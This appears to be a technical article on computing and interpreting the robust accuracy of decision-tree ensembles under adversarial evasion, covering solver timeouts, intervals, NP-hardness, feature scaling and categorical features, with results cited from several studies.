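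Definitions vary slightly. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* defines its figure as the share of rows whose predicted class stays the same, whether or not it is correct, but its results never exceed the models' ordinary accuracy, so the figure evidently includes only correctly classified rows. A high figure can still have a trivial cause. In the German credit data, 70% of applicants are good risks, so a model that approves everyone has a robust accuracy of about 70% at any radius. The study's ordinary forests also had a robust accuracy of 70%, with an ordinary accuracy of 73%.

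### How unsettled rows turn the figure into an interval

Suppose a developer checks a credit model on 500 rows, with a time limit for each. The solver proves 410 rows robust. For another 60, the model is wrong or the solver finds an evading input. The solver runs out of time on the last 30. The model classifies all 30 correctly, because a single prediction is enough to identify a misclassified row and count it among the 60.

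- If all 30 rows have evading inputs, robust accuracy is 410/500 = 82%.
- If none of them has one, robust accuracy is 440/500 = 88%.

The checks establish only that the figure lies between 82% and 88%. Calzavara and colleagues use the same rule and write such results with a ± sign, here 85% ± 3. Unlike a statistical margin of error, this interval is certain to contain the true figure, and its middle is no more likely than its ends.

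Leaving out the 30 unsettled rows would give 410/470, or about 87%, which assumes that those rows are robust as often as the settled ones. That is doubtful, because a solver tends to finish quickly when an evading input is easy to find or when few thresholds are within reach, so the rows it cannot settle are probably unusual.

Methods that need less computation can narrow the interval. If an attack finds evading inputs for 10 of the 30 rows, the upper limit falls to 86%. If a sound but incomplete verifier proves another 12 robust, the lower limit rises to 84.4%, and eight rows remain undecided.

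Giving the solver more time helps only up to a point. Calzavara and colleagues tried several time limits on about 4,200 images of digits, with an ordinary forest of 101 trees.

| Time limit per image | Unsettled images | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 434 | 10 points |
| 1 minute | 190 | 5 points |
| 2 minutes | 168 | 4 points |
| 3 minutes | 166 | 4 points |
| 10 minutes | 166 | 4 points |

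At ten minutes per image, increasing memory from 4 GB to 32 GB also reduced the number of unresolved images from 342 to 216. Two laboratories with different amounts of memory could therefore report different but correct intervals for the same model.

Some intervals are too wide to be useful. For one boosted spam detector, robust accuracy lay between 61% and 97%, a gap that Calzavara and colleagues call "unacceptable for a credible security verification". They gave no figure where more than 90% of the rows timed out.

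Even with no unsettled rows, the figure is exact only for the rows tested. If the 500 rows are a random sample of applicants, sampling error widens the range for all applicants from 82–88% to roughly 79–91%, at 95% confidence. More solver time reduces the uncertainty from unsettled rows, and testing more rows reduces the sampling error. Chen and colleagues ran the exact method on 50 rows for their slowest datasets. With 50 rows, a robust accuracy of 85% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way.

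### Evidence for evasion and evidence for robustness

When a row has an evading input, the developer can publish that input. Anyone with access to the model can then check the input by running the model on it once, comparing the classes and measuring its distance from the row. This check does not depend on how the developer found the input or whether the solver works properly.

A proof of robustness has to cover every input within the radius. Cascioli and colleagues list three possible outputs of a search: an evading input, the answer that none exists, or a timeout. The second output comes with no proof that a reader can check, and for ensembles in general, a short proof may not exist. Deciding whether a row is robust is coNP-complete. If every robust row had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, this problem would also be in NP, and because every coNP problem reduces to it,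 NP would equal coNP.

Particular rows can still have short proofs. If the highest reachable leaf values of all the trees add up to a negative number, a list of those leaves, one per tree, proves that an input of class −1 is robust. For a single tree, or an ensemble trained to be easy to check, the reader can rerun a fast algorithm. Otherwise, a certificate would have to list the cases the solver went through and explain why the class cannot change in each. For the earlier example with trees A, B and C, the list at radius 2 has five combinations of leaves, all with negative sums. For a large ensemble, it could have billions of entries.

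Without a certificate, the reader has to trust that the solver did not miss any evading inputs, which would raise the reported figure. If the solver reports a false evading input, running the model on it reveals the error. In the example, outsiders can confirm the 60 failures this way if the developer publishes the evading inputs, but they have to take the 410 proofs on trust. They could expose an error by successfully attacking any of those 410 rows, but failed attacks, however many, would not confirm the proofs.

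A correct solver can also prove something about the wrong model, because it works on a formula derived from the trees. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) checks a boosted model of lateral spreading, in which an earthquake makes soft ground slide sideways. It turns the model's 100 trees, with 2,380 leaves in total, into nested "if" expressions, and rounds every threshold and leaf value to a 32-bit number to match XGBoost's arithmetic. Without this rounding, the proof would apply to a slightly different model. The formula still adds the leaf values exactly, while the running program rounds as it adds, which could matter for a score extremely close to the cut-off.

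Cascioli and colleagues use the asymmetry to save time. Their "mixed" method first searches over a few features for an evading input, and runs the full search only if this reduced search finds none or times out. It finds an evading input whenever the full search would, so robust accuracy is unaffected. However, that input may not be the nearest one, so its distance may overstate r*. The method needed the full search for about 8% of inputs to boosted models and 22% of inputs to forests. With the integer program, it was 1.6 to 5.5 times as fast as the full search on boosted models.

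### Two mistaken inferences from NP-hardness

Exact figures can be feasible for ensembles of realistic size even though exact checking is NP-hard, because the hardness is worst-case and a robust accuracy requires answers for only one ensemble and a few hundred or thousand rows. Kantchelian and colleagues computed exact minimal perturbations for a model of 1,000 trees in the same paper that contains their hardness proof. In the digit experiment above, the solver settled about 90% of the images within a second each. But nobody can promise such results in advance for every model, and the difficulty also arises in practice, since 166 images were still unresolved after ten minutes.

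The NP-hardness of evasion does not guarantee that a trained model is protected. It implies only that some combinations of ensemble and input are hard, and a given model may not appear in any of them. Encryption, by contrast, relies on problems that are believed to be hard for nearly every randomly chosen key.

The attacker's task is also easier than the verifier's, because an attacker needs only an evading input close enough for the purpose, while a verifier has to find the nearest one or prove that none exists within the radius. On the HIGGS particle data, computing r* took 68 minutes per input on average. An attack that Chen and colleagues tested took under four seconds and found evading inputs at an average distance of 0.015, with each feature scaled from 0 to 1. That distance is about five times the average r*, but only 1.5% of each feature's range. In Cascioli and colleagues' experiments,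 Veritas processed 10,000 inputs to a boosted model in 6.4 seconds on the forest cover data and in 12 minutes on its slowest dataset.

Evasion is easy if the distance from the original record does not matter. An attacker who knows one record of the desired class can binary search along the line between it and the original, and needs only about twenty predictions to find a point where the class changes. This works on every ensemble, including those built from 3-SAT formulas, but the point it finds may be far from the original.

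An attacker rarely needs to succeed on every row. If an attack works on 12% of spam messages, a spammer who writes ten unrelated ones has about a 72% chance of getting at least one through, even if a solver times out on the other 88%.

### Choices that affect the figure in tabular studies

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, the 2025 comparison of eight training methods, reports single figures rather than intervals. Each figure is the median of seven runs, so it describes a training method rather than one model that a bank could deploy. The comparison allowed each method 48 hours per dataset for training, tuning and checking, and left out any that did not finish, so two methods have no results on the three largest datasets.

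The study cut the large datasets to 10,000 rows, about 2,000 of them for testing. Where possible, it also made the classes more balanced. Its formula would shrink a class from 73% of the rows to 67%. Robust accuracy on such a sample can differ from robust accuracy on the original data, especially for fraud, which is rare in practice. Calzavara and colleagues also reduced a test set, from about 100,000 web pages to about 4,200, but kept the original proportions of spam and legitimate pages.

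The meaning of a radius depends on how the features are scaled. Chen and colleagues scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 to make datasets comparable. The 2025 study doesn't mention scaling where it describes its setup, but its radius of 0.0033 for the Adult income data makes little sense without it, since that dataset's numerical features are whole numbers. If the study used the same scale as Chen and colleagues, the radius converts to the original units as follows.

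| Feature | Range in the Adult data | Largest permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 17 to 90 years | 0.24 years |
| Working week | 1 to 99 hours | 0.32 hours |
| Capital gain | $0 to $99,999 | $330 |

Tree-training programs usually place a threshold halfway between two values in the data, which for age means at least half a year from either value. A change of 0.24 years therefore rarely crosses a threshold, so the check barely tests age and mostly tests features with large ranges, such as capital gains. The ordinary forests had a robust accuracy of 84% on this dataset, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 85%.

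The study set the radius by its effect on an ordinary forest. This is more systematic than picking a round number, but the same radius does not reliably have the same effect on other models. On the credit card fraud data, the radius was 0.000152. In the main experiment, attacks within this radius reduced the accuracy of the ordinary forests from 77% to 10%, far more than the intended drop of a tenth. Groot forests, which the study trained for robustness, fell only from 77% to 76%.

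Categorical features are harder to fit into a single distance. The 2025 study numbers the categories, which puts occupation 3 close to occupation 4 and far from occupation 12, although the order is arbitrary. It acknowledges this problem for features with more than three categories. The usual alternative, one 0/1 feature per category, makes all categories equally far apart. But the thresholds then normally lie at 0.5, so an attacker with a small L-infinity radius cannot change any category. This helps explain why Calzavara and colleagues' large-spread malware detector had a robust accuracy of 88%, the same as its ordinary accuracy, at radius 0.015 under each of L1, L2 and L-infinity distance.

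Whole-number features cause an error in the other direction. Most exact checks let them take fractional values, so an evading input might describe an applicant with 2.5 children. A proof of robustness still holds, because it covers the whole numbers too, but a row counted as evaded may have no valid evading input. For such features, the reported figure is a lower bound on robustness to changes that could occur.

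*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool called AURORA on a boosted model that detects network intrusions. AURORA can round whole-number features after an attack and keep exactly one category active per categorical feature. It also gives less weight to attacks that exceed a plausibility limit. The limit is generous, because an attack that switches every categorical feature and changes nothing else incurs no penalty. AURORA leaves no rows unsettled, because each of its five attack methods must produce an attempt for every row. Its results are still not exact, because a failed attempt does not prove that the row is robust. Its final score combines several measures of attack success, so it is not a share of rows.

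All these figures also rest on the assumption that the correct class is the same everywhere within the radius. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one feature changes, but a rejection may now be the right decision.

Chandra and colleagues tested how often the data support a change of class. They ran Chen and colleagues' verifier on about 2,200 random test rows of ijcnn1, a standard two-class dataset, and it reported 258 violations of robustness. In 35 of these cases, training examples of both classes lay within the radius of the test row, so a change of class was to be expected. In 137, all the nearby training examples had the same class, which suggests a real flaw in the model. The other 86 had too few training examples nearby to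 tell.
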